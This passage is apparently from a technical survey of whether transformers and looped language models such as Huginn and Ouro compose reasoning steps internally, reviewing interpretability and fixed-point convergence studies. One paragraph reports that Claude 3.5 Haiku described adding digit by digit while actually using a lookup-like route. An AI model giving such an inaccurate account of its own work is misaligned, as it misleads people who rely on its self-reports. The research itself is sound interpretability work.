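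*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested how well models learn to follow short chains from general text. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that required following one of these links. All the facts were in the prompt, so the model did not need to recall any. Guessing would score 33.3%, and after a trillion tokens of training no model with 8 billion parameters reliably did better. Results were similar with other wordings, answer formats and two-hop questions. These models were not looped, so the result is stronger evidence about the training data than about what looping could add.

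### Shortcuts around a chain

A model may answer a question that has the form of a chain without following the chain. Researchers have studied this mainly in ordinary transformers, using two-hop questions that the model must answer without writing anything first. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the intermediate result, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave 45,595 such prompts to LLaMA-2 models. Describing the singer made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally in about 70% of cases. In about 60% of cases, against 50% by chance, pushing the hidden state towards Stevie Wonder moved the answer closer to the one the model gives when asked directly about his mother. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. The evidence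 was strong for some types of question and almost absent for others. Yang and colleagues expect models to combine several routes to an answer, from matching words that often occur together to working through both hops.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, first removed questions that a model could answer without combining facts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they tried "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and dropped the question if either produced "Yoko Ono". On the remaining questions, the hops appeared in order. When a 40-layer LLaMA 2 model answered correctly, John Lennon became readable at about layer 8 on average and Yoko Ono at about layer 17. When models failed, copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct up to 66% of the errors, if the researchers picked the best pair of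 layers for each question. This fits Kohli and colleagues' explanation of why looping helps with such questions.

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts it depends on. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may answer "United States" only because her name and the country often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) used only questions whose first and last terms never shared a document in a collection of 4.8 billion, and excluded answers that a model could guess from part of the question. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, correctly answered 7.6% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts. Averaged over many models, the success rate was about a third of that on similar questions without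 the filters.

They also checked an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities. In 85.3% of them, the first and last terms occurred together at least once in a large public training corpus. This result covers one set of questions, not text in general, but it shows that the ends of a chain about well-known people can easily appear together. A model can also store such a link directly. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Ju and colleagues (2024) found neurons that connect the first and last entities of a chain without going through the middle one.

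The success rate depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of the filtered questions whose bridge entity was a country and 5.7% of those where it was a year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together. If so, whether a model takes two steps depends on how its training text covered the subject, and would be hard to predict from the form of a question.

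With longer chains, the results of the hops don't even appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, using only those where the model got both the full question and each separate fact right. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the work of Biran and colleagues. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. An answer that appears before the first intermediate result can't have come from following the chain in order, and Liu and colleagues propose that early layers instead recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but the reversal persisted when Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful ones.

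Invented facts remove the link between famous names but leave other shortcuts. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about made-up families, with two to ten relations to combine. In one, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother, which makes Juan Kenneth's grandson. The last two relations don't change the answer, so a model can almost ignore them. Models trained further on these stories learned to attend less to brothers and sisters.

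The same study offers some direct evidence that stepwise computation competes with general language ability. Some of the larger pretrained models, with up to 14 billion parameters, needed more layers to reach plausible answers for longer chains, but most smaller ones did not. Curth and colleagues also trained several models on the task in two ways. When they updated all the weights, longer chains took more layers, but the models lost their general language ability entirely. When they updated only the attention weights, the models kept that ability and solved short and long chains at about the same depth. A looped model trained on text must also keep its block useful for ordinary words in every iteration.

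Shortcuts can also appear on graph tasks. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found that models trained to answer graph questions directly relied heavily on how many arrows pointed to each candidate answer. Models trained to reason in hidden states before answering relied on this count much less.

### When the text contains the steps

When a text includes the intermediate steps, a model mostly doesn't need to chain them together within a single token's computation. In a textbook solution to 2\*3+1, for example, the 6 has usually already appeared when the model has to predict the 7. The loss on such a passage rewards computing one step per token, and rewards a chain of steps within one token's computation only where the writer left steps out.

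Models reason far better in writing than silently. In the tests by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the filtered questions when it could write out its reasoning and 7.6% when it could not. Larger models also gained much more from writing than from reasoning silently. A looped model can do more computation per token than an ordinary one, but it learns from the same text and can use the same written steps. Learning to take several steps silently is therefore less useful to it, though still of some use because some writers skip steps.

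### Serial text and whether its steps transfer

Some text does have serial structure. Mathematics and code contain many chains of steps with one correct value at each step. A program that sets x to 3, doubles it, adds 1 and prints the result produces 6 and then 7, and training on a file that records the output rewards a model for working through those steps. If such text made up one in fifty of Ouro's 7.7 trillion training tokens, it would amount to 154 billion tokens. A model might learn stepwise computation from this text and reuse it whenever a question needs it.

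A model that describes serial steps may not have used them, though. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

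Some evidence suggests that general training can teach real composition. Yang, Kassner and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an open model, with access to all its training text and to copies of the model saved throughout training. In 110 cases, the model at some point knew both of the facts needed to answer a question that combined them. In only 12 of these did it learn the two facts first and then begin to answer the question, although the question's first and last terms had never appeared in the same training sequence.

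The evidence is mixed on whether models can reuse steps learned on one subject for another. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people, and included text that combined facts for only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions about those people, but never about the others, even when the models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy. If this holds for looped models trained on text, steps learned on one subject would not carry over to another.

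Kohli and colleagues' looped models combined facts that they had never practised combining. However, the experiment withheld single facts at random, and each invented entity had about 20 facts, so nearly every entity still took part in other combinations. Karmim and colleagues withheld whole people, which is closer to the case of an obscure person or event that a model has only read about in plain statements. Kohli and colleagues' result does not show that a looped model would pass Karmim and colleagues' test.

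## Does distributed computation leave any discrete algorithm to follow?

Even if training on text taught a looped model to chain steps together, those steps might be impossible to find, because a language model does so much at once. While it predicts one word, its hidden state holds information about the topic, the grammar, the tone, the people in the text and many possible next words. The hidden state represents far more of these features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Each layer updates many of them in parallel at every token position, and several partial computations may support the same answer. If so, each iteration advances hundreds of computations a little without completing any, and we couldn't match it to a particular reasoning step.

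This argument relies on the overlap between features, parallel routes to the same answer, and the spread of work over token positions. Of these, the overlap is the weakest reason to doubt that iterations correspond to reasoning steps.

### Overlapping features

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a likely reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

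In the simplest picture, each feature is a vector of length 1. The model switches a feature on by adding its vector to the hidden state, and a later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the state with the same vector. If all the vectors were at right angles, the dot product would be exactly 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. A state of d numbers has room for only d vectors at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In 2,048 dimensions, two vectors with random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√2048, or 0.022, so they are within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

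The cost is interference. Suppose that k other features are active, all with random directions. Each adds an error to the reading, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the typical size of the total error is the square root of that:

interference ≈ √(k/d)

With 50 active features in 2,048 dimensions, the interference is √(50/2048) ≈ 0.16. The reading is then about 1 ± 0.16 for an active feature and 0 ± 0.16 for an inactive one. With a cut-off at 0.5, about seven in 10,000 readings are wrong. In Huginn's 5,280 dimensions, the interference from 50 features would be about 0.10.

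It is therefore easy to check a state for one known feature, such as "the product is 6", but much harder to list everything the state contains. If a model had 100,000 features, around 70 inactive ones would pass the cut-off by chance, more than the 50 that are active. These figures are only a rough guide, because real features do not have random directions and training can reduce interference between features that often occur together.

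A model can store values in superposition and still update them in discrete steps, though superposition makes the values harder to read. While working out 2\*3+1, a looped model could add the vector for "the product is 6" in one iteration, then read it in the next and add the vector for "the answer is 7". Each vector would overlap with many others, but this interference would not change the order of the steps. The small network in each layer can also apply a cut-off, so that a reading of 0.84 or 1.16 counts as 1 and errors do not build up from one iteration to the next. The model does not have to erase the 6 either; old nodes stayed readable for a while in Sesodia and colleagues' models.

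### Many rules for one subtraction

Parallel computation is harder to reconcile with discrete steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four ordinary language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter. When they kept only those parts of Llama 3 8B and replaced the rest with their average outputs, the model retained 96% of its full performance. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the small networks in the second half of the model produced the answer.

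In each of those 16 layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) were enough for the model to answer correctly. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and only their combined effect makes it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this unordered collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

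Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by only 29% on average, from 95%, because other rules still supported the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves, and that their models read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, so a model reading one digit at a time might work differently.

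This is good evidence against a textbook algorithm inside a single subtraction. But step alignment requires only that a model finish one subtraction and use the result in the next calculation, which the experiment did not test. The experiment does suggest that a step may take longer than one iteration. If a looped model spread a subtraction over 16 layers, as Llama 3 8B does, the work would fill a third of an iteration in Ouro-2.6B but four iterations in Huginn. The score for 158 might then rise gradually over those four iterations, which would look like iterative refinement even though the model was carrying out one step of a longer calculation.

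Later work suggests that a single operation can be more compact. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons represent numbers as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum of 95, the circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, and the one with period 50 has 45 and 95 at the same position. Only the circles together determine the answer. This account involves about a hundredth as many neurons as the earlier one. Both describe parallel work, but if the newer one is right, addition happens in one layer, and a single iteration of either looped model would have room for it.

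A computation can also have ordered stages above the level of a single operation. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model trained on sums in which some numbers were variables. Attention fetches the values, and the same circuit then adds them whether or not the problem contains variables. Like the small looped models described earlier, this model was trained only on arithmetic. For large models, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a study of word problems by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models first represent the operation they need and then compute the result. Many rules can run in parallel within each stage while the stages still occur in order.

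### Two routes to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced parallel routes in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method developed by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The method replaces the model's small networks with a substitute built from 30 million features, many of which have recognisable meanings. The researchers traced which features influenced which on a given prompt, then checked the results by changing the same features in the original model.

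In the earlier sum of 36 and 59, the lookup table for nearby numbers led to an estimate of about 92. A second route used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and together the two routes gave 95. Neither route involves the intermediate results of the written method, 15 and a carried 1, so a probe trained to find the carried 1 might fail even though the model adds correctly.

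The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in ordinary text, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The model added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned a piece of arithmetic that it reused even when the prompt contained no explicit sum.

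Claude completed the two-hop prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly by first identifying Texas and partly through a shortcut that did not depend on that step. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, so the intermediate step influenced the answer despite the shortcut.

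In a looped model, two such routes could finish in different iterations. The shortcut might make Austin the top answer after the first iteration, with Texas becoming readable only in the second. In ordinary models, Liu and colleagues saw the answers to longer chains appear before the intermediate results. An observer who found Texas after Austin could not tell whether the model had used Texas to reach the answer, confirmed an answer it already had, or recalled a related fact. Intervening on Texas might not settle the matter, because the shortcut could still produce Austin.

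These traces cover a small and favourable sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mainly present the successes. A computation with a few clear features is easier to trace than one that combines hundreds of weak ones, so the published cases probably overstate how often models take discrete steps. In some of the medical examples, the model seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some less clinically sound than others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people need a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of tens of words.

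### Work spread over token positions

A looped model updates the vector at every token position in every iteration. For a prompt of 200 tokens, four iterations of Ouro produce 800 vectors and 32 iterations of Huginn produce 6,400. An intermediate result could be in any of them.

It is easy to miss a computation by examining the wrong position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet, and it followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break, so anyone who examined only the position just before "rabbit" would have missed the plan. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined.

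Positions can also be at different stages of the same problem. In (4+17)\*2+7, the vector at the closing bracket could hold 21 after the first iteration, while the vector at the end of the expression might still lack some of the numbers needed for the final result. Attention can carry the 21 from the bracket to the end but not back. This limits where a result can go but does not determine in which iteration each position uses it.

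Computation spread over many positions can still follow an ordered algorithm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models solved a sequence from left to right at a steady speed, which the researchers could see because they knew the correct value at every position. For ordinary text, they would not know which values to look for or where. This problem grows with prompt length, and more accurate probes would not solve it.

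### The concepts that carry the reasoning

The best evidence that a readable sequence can survive all this parallel activity comes from ordinary models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words but had not written. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens, except that it first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, J:

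J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

J measures how a small change in the state at one layer would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It therefore shows what a state tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged.

The result is one direction for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the dimensions, so they overlap, and Gurnee and colleagues describe each state with a small set of them. Typically about 25 were active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state, leaving the rest without such simple labels.

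This small part had a large effect on reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider direction might have already contained some of the answer, so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

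In another test, they built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part they could name with the lens and a remainder. The remainder held most of the variation. The table shows how often replacing each part with the same part from another concept produced the answer matching that other concept, on 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
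|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The nameable part of the concept's representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the nameable part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the remainder influenced the answer almost entirely by changing the nameable part further on. Measures of the whole hidden state mostly reflect the remainder, so they could miss the reasoning. Wang and Reid also applied the lens to Ouro and Huginn and found that the nameable part and the remainder behave differently.

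Intermediate results also appeared in order in one longer calculation, (4+17)\*2+7. The lens's top reading on Opus 4.5 was 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. The readings for all three had begun to rise together in earlier layers and separated only about 70% of the way through the model. Activation patching confirmed the order. The calculation looks parallel in its early stages and sequential in its later ones.

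Much of what a model does bypasses these concepts. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest nameable concepts at every position over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on multi-hop questions dropped almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. At most positions in ordinary text, removing the concepts changed the next-word prediction much less than it changed answers to multi-hop questions. Models also used some quantities without representing them in nameable form. When continuing fixed-width text, Claude broke its lines at about the right place although no number appeared in the lens. When asked for a line's length, it did represent the count in nameable form, and changing that count changed its answer.

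The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. Exchanging concepts worked poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the model calculates with them in another form, and exchanging the intermediate concept failed in at least 30% of two-hop trials. The questions also had known, one-word intermediate results, as algorithmic tasks do.

### Several lines of reasoning at once

Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning can pursue several directions at once. If it does, a search for one current value will fail, but the computation may still have steps. Suppose a model must decide whether a traveller can get from Paris to Rome in three train journeys. A written chain of thought would try one route at a time. A looped model could instead perform each step on a set of towns, representing every town one journey from Paris after the first iteration, every town two journeys away after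 the second, and so on. A probe for "the current town" would give a confused reading, while a separate probe for each town would show the set growing. The interference among fifty towns in 2,048 dimensions would be 0.16, as before.

This works only if all the routes advance together. If one route had reached Italy while another was still in Lyon, no iteration would correspond to a particular number of journeys.

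Ordinary models do represent several candidates at once, as with "rabbit" and "habit". In another example, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Claude represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the leading diagnosis and disorders of the bile system as alternatives. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed Claude's suggested question to one about loss of appetite, which would fit the alternatives. However, a model could weigh competing answers like these without running several chains of reasoning.

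Gurnee and colleagues found signs that running several chains at once is difficult. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. But nearly all of an 80-word list could appear at once when the words came from one category. Claude could think about two concepts at the same position, but had difficulty with a multi-step sum while keeping another concept in mind. They also fed it blends of two country names. In the early layers, the state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model it was close to one country or the other. These results cover only nameable concepts in models without loops, and a looped model could learn to hold more.

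### What remains of the argument

Superposition affects how a model stores values, not the order in which it computes them, so it gives no reason to expect that the model lacks steps. For two-hop questions with a one-word intermediate result, the larger Claude models usually changed their answer when researchers changed that result, so the claim that no discrete algorithm remains is too strong. If looped models work similarly, some of their reasoning could also pass through readable intermediate results.

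Given the evidence on parallel rules, we still can't safely assume that an operation takes one iteration, particularly in a model with a block as small as Huginn's. When a model uses parallel routes, the order of the intermediate results doesn't show which computation decided the answer, even if it is the expected order. The computation is also spread over token positions, which remains a practical obstacle when researchers don't know which token to examine.

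The argument applies best to ordinary text prediction, most of which Claude could do without its nameable concepts. A looped model trained on text would probably use much of every iteration for such prediction. An iteration could then advance a chain of reasoning in a small part of the hidden state while the rest changed for unrelated reasons.

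## Does repeating the same layers push a model toward gradual refinement?

Any language model is hard to follow step by step, because text lacks clean chains of reasoning and the computation is spread over many features. Looping adds another difficulty. When the same calculation runs repeatedly on its own output, the results often settle, with each change smaller than the last. If a looped model works like this, its iterations refine one answer, and there may be no intermediate results to read.

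### When repetition settles

Gradient descent, to which Huginn's designers compared their loop, shows the effect in one line of arithmetic. Suppose y is always some multiple w of x, and we have two observations: y is 3 when x is 1, and 6 when x is 2. The answer is w = 3. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, each iteration replaces w with

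w − 0.1 × (5w − 15) = 0.5w + 1.5

where 5w − 15 is the slope of half the total squared error. Starting from 0, the guesses are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on. The error halves every time, from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75. At w = 3 the rule returns 3, so 3 is a fixed point.

The same reasoning works for a hidden state. Write F(h) for one iteration on a given prompt, and ‖h − g‖ for the distance between two states. Suppose that an iteration always brings two states closer together by at least some factor L below 1:

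‖F(h) − F(g)‖ ≤ L ‖h − g‖

Mathematicians call such a function a contraction, and a contraction always has exactly one fixed point, h\*. Since F(h\*) = h\*, the distance to it after t iterations is

‖h(t) − h\*‖ = ‖F(h(t−1)) − F(h\*)‖ ≤ L ‖h(t−1) − h\*‖

Applying this inequality t times gives

‖h(t) − h\*‖ ≤ L^t ‖h(0) − h\*‖

If L is 0.5, the distance after eight iterations is at most 0.5^8, or 1/256, of the starting distance. In the example, the error falls from 3 to about 0.012.

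The changes between iterations shrink at the same rate. With L = 0.5, the eighth iteration can move the state at most 1/128 as far as the first did. A model that replaced node 11 with node 6 and then with node 2, in changes of about the same size, could not be a contraction. But the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that L is below 1, so a looped model may follow this bound but doesn't have to.

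### Why training rewards an early answer

Ouro's training scores the prediction at the end of every iteration against the same correct token. Suppose its four iterations count equally and there are eight plausible candidates for the token. A model that works in steps might give all eight the same probability for three iterations, then give the right one a probability of 1 after the fourth. Its losses would be 3, 3, 3 and 0 bits, an average of 2.25. A refining model might give the right token a probability of 1/4 after the first iteration and 1/2 after each of the others, for losses of 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, an average of 1.25. The refining model has the lower loss, although its final prediction is worse.

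In the real model, the exit gate sets the weights. Zhu and colleagues add an entropy term to the training objective that discourages the gate from putting all the weight on one iteration, so some reward for early answers remains throughout training.

Scoring every iteration rewards early answers, but a model can reach an early answer through steps. The pressure applies only to what the output layer reads. When computing 2\*3+1, a model could keep the 6 in one part of its hidden state while its output layer predicts the best current guess at the answer. It could also do both operations in its first iteration, which has 24 or 48 layers. In Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary 32-layer model, a loss at intermediate layers was even associated with nodes appearing in order.

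Huginn's loss depends only on the final prediction, but the block receives no information about which iteration will be the last, so training favors having an answer ready whenever the run might stop. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations from a skewed distribution, in which most runs are shorter than the average of about 32 and a few are much longer. Their formula gives fewer than ten iterations only about 2% of the time. The pressure to have an answer ready is therefore strong from about the tenth iteration and almost absent in the first few, where working in steps would raise the loss little.

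Huginn's accuracy gains shrink as it runs more iterations, as we would expect from gradual refinement. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, it scored 34.9% after one iteration, 57.2% after four, 66.1% after eight, 68.4% after 16 and 69.9% after 32, where guessing would score 25%. In small looped models, Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from 4 layers to 8 helped about as much as going from 24 to 48. These shrinking gains are weak evidence for refinement, because the average over many questions could rise just as smoothly if each question needed its own number of steps and the model got it right only at the last one.

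In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model learned early on to ignore the state from the previous iteration, so it predicted text equally well after one iteration and after 32. Such a block has L = 0 and settles at its fixed point after one iteration. Geiping and colleagues traced the failure to the model's initial weights and normalisation, which rescales the hidden state between operations. For the final run, they rearranged the normalisation and lowered the learning rate.

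Input re-injection makes refinement possible, because each correction needs the data again, though it doesn't directly reward refinement. It also lets a contraction give different answers to different prompts. Without it, F would be the same function for every prompt of a given length and would have only one fixed point, so after enough iterations all those prompts would lead to the same state and the same answer.

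Yang and colleagues tested small regression models with and without re-injection of the input. When they ran the models for more iterations than in training, the version with re-injection stayed at its fixed point, while the error of the version without it grew quickly. Ouro doesn't re-inject its prompt, so its hidden state must preserve the differences between prompts and can't shrink them all. The contraction argument therefore applies much better to Huginn than to Ouro.

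### Refinement in networks without loops

The idea that deep networks refine an estimate came from image classifiers whose layers did not share weights. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that successive blocks estimate the same features more and more accurately.

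This would explain why researchers could remove almost any layer from a residual network with little harm. Removing a layer from an older 15-layer network without residual connections raised its error to about 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. If each layer computed a new result from the last one, removing a layer should always do this much damage. Greff and colleagues also ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network. In three of its four stages, the blocks' estimates of a feature were right on average, and in every stage the spread of their errors narrowed from block to block.

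Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason. If a block adds a small change F(h) to the state h, the loss afterwards is approximately

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. To lower the loss, F(h) must point against g, which makes the block a step of gradient descent on the hidden state. They measured the angle between the two in classifiers of small images, and every block pointed against the gradient, the later ones most clearly. In some of the networks, the first few blocks did something different. They changed the state a great deal, and removing them ruined the predictions.

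These networks showed refinement without repeating any layers, so we should expect some refinement in language models with or without loops. When Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated layers by making the later blocks share weights, the activations exploded and the network did worse on new images, until they gave each repetition its own normalisation statistics. A looped language model has a further difficulty, because the same weights have to make both the large early changes and the small late ones.

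### Four looped models run for 128 iterations

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of trained looped models settle. Besides Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, they studied Parcae, which Prairie and colleagues (2026) designed for stable looping, and a looped model that McLeish and colleagues (2026) converted from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They ran each model for 128 iterations on 256 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. For each layer of the block, they tracked how far the hidden state was from its value in the last iteration.

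| Model | Iterations in training | Prompt re-injected | Reaches a fixed point | Similarity to an ordinary model's stages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 on average | yes | yes | −0.24 |
| Converted Llama | 32 | yes | yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae | 8 on average | yes | yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | no | no | 0.47 |

Three of the models settled quickly. Ouro kept drifting, although its changes between iterations became small. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens circled or slid instead of settling. A long system prompt (instructions placed before the question) raised this to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues caution that these percentages depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

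Blayney and colleagues proved that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it also reaches a fixed point, which can differ from layer to layer. The layers can therefore keep changing the state within each iteration, but the state follows the same path every time and ends where it started.

Ouro is the only one of the four without re-injection, but the models also differ in other ways. Blayney and colleagues ran untrained 12-layer models to isolate the effect of design. Most designs settled with re-injection, and none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation was unstable even with re-injection, so the lack of re-injection can't be the whole explanation.

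They also measured one part of the update in trained models, the matrix that carries the old state into the next iteration. Its spectral radius, the factor by which each repeated multiplication eventually scales a vector, was 0.48 for the converted Llama. On its own, this matrix would shrink a distance to about 1/355 in eight iterations. But 0.48 is not the L of the bound, because it leaves out everything the layers add.

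When the state settles, attention settles too. Blayney and colleagues proved that the change in a layer's attention pattern between iterations is at most a constant times the change in its input. In the models they studied, each layer's pattern closely resembled its pattern in other iterations, though for Ouro this held only over the first eight. This similarity counts against long chains of steps, because a model that follows a path has to read a different arrow at each hop. Once its attention stops changing, it reads the same tokens in the same proportions every time. However, the researchers averaged over all attention heads, so a few heads could have kept changing while the rest did not.

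### A whole model's work in every iteration

Earlier researchers found that ordinary transformers process text in stages. Roughly, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for classifying the text, and late layers narrow down the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that each iteration of a looped model repeats this whole cycle, rather than the stages being spread across iterations, with mixing in the first and prediction in the last.

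They measured mixing by how evenly attention spreads over earlier tokens, and compared how it rises and falls within one iteration with how it does so across all the layers of an ordinary model. The similarity was strong for the converted Llama and Parcae, moderate for Ouro, and absent for Huginn. They attribute Huginn's result to its normalisation after every layer, which prevents the very large activations that seem to produce the stages. When they removed these activations from the converted Llama, its stages no longer resembled the ordinary model's.

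Ouro and Parcae are better evidence than the converted Llama that looped models develop the cycle themselves, because they were trained with loops from the start, while the converted Llama inherited its stages from the original model. Ouro was trained with a loss at every iteration, which might have forced each iteration to act like a complete model. But Blayney and colleagues also found the cycle in small models they trained with four iterations and a loss only on the final prediction, though they advise caution because of the small scale.

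Under the logit lens, Ouro's accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped in the early layers of each later iteration and then recovered. The model had apparently converted its prediction back into a form it could process further, revised it, and converted it into a prediction again. This cycle makes each iteration look like a full attempt at predicting the next token rather than one step towards it.

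However, a model that worked in steps could also repeat the same stages in every iteration. To follow a path, it would have to gather information from the list of arrows, work out the current node and write down the next one each time. The kind of processing, which Blayney and colleagues measured, would stay the same, and only the content would change.

Their other results on refinement are mixed. In Huginn, a linear probe's accuracy at picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions rose substantially over about the first ten iterations and then levelled off, which is consistent with refinement. But across the main models, the predicted distribution over tokens didn't become meaningfully more concentrated from one iteration to the next. It should have if refinement meant growing steadily more certain of one answer.

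Settling seems to help when a model runs for more iterations than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with at most 16 loop iterations, varying only the factor by which each iteration scales the old state. With a factor of 0.25, the model stayed stable up to 128 iterations. With a factor of 1, its hidden state kept growing, its predictions got worse beyond the trained range, and its stages drifted. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

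### Making the fixed point the answer

The finding that most looped models settle has already influenced the design of new ones. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, cite it as the motivation for their attractor models. A large ordinary transformer, called the backbone, makes a first guess at the output, y(0). A smaller looped module then refines it:

y(t+1) = G(y(t), y(0))

The model stops when the change becomes small enough or it reaches a maximum number of iterations, then predicts from the final state. Refinement is explicit in this design because the output layer can read every y(t) directly, so each one is a draft of the same prediction.

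During training, the backbone's first guess moved close enough to the fixed point that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the looped module afterward with little loss of quality. If the module had been computing a necessary step, such as the product in 2\*3+1, removing it should have reduced quality more, unless the backbone had also learned to do that step.

Refining a whole answer can also solve problems that people usually solve in steps. An attractor model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard sudokus. So a model's success on a puzzle that seems to need steps is not evidence that it works in steps. This result doesn't tell us what Huginn or Ouro does, since neither has a large backbone that proposes an answer first, as the attractor model does.

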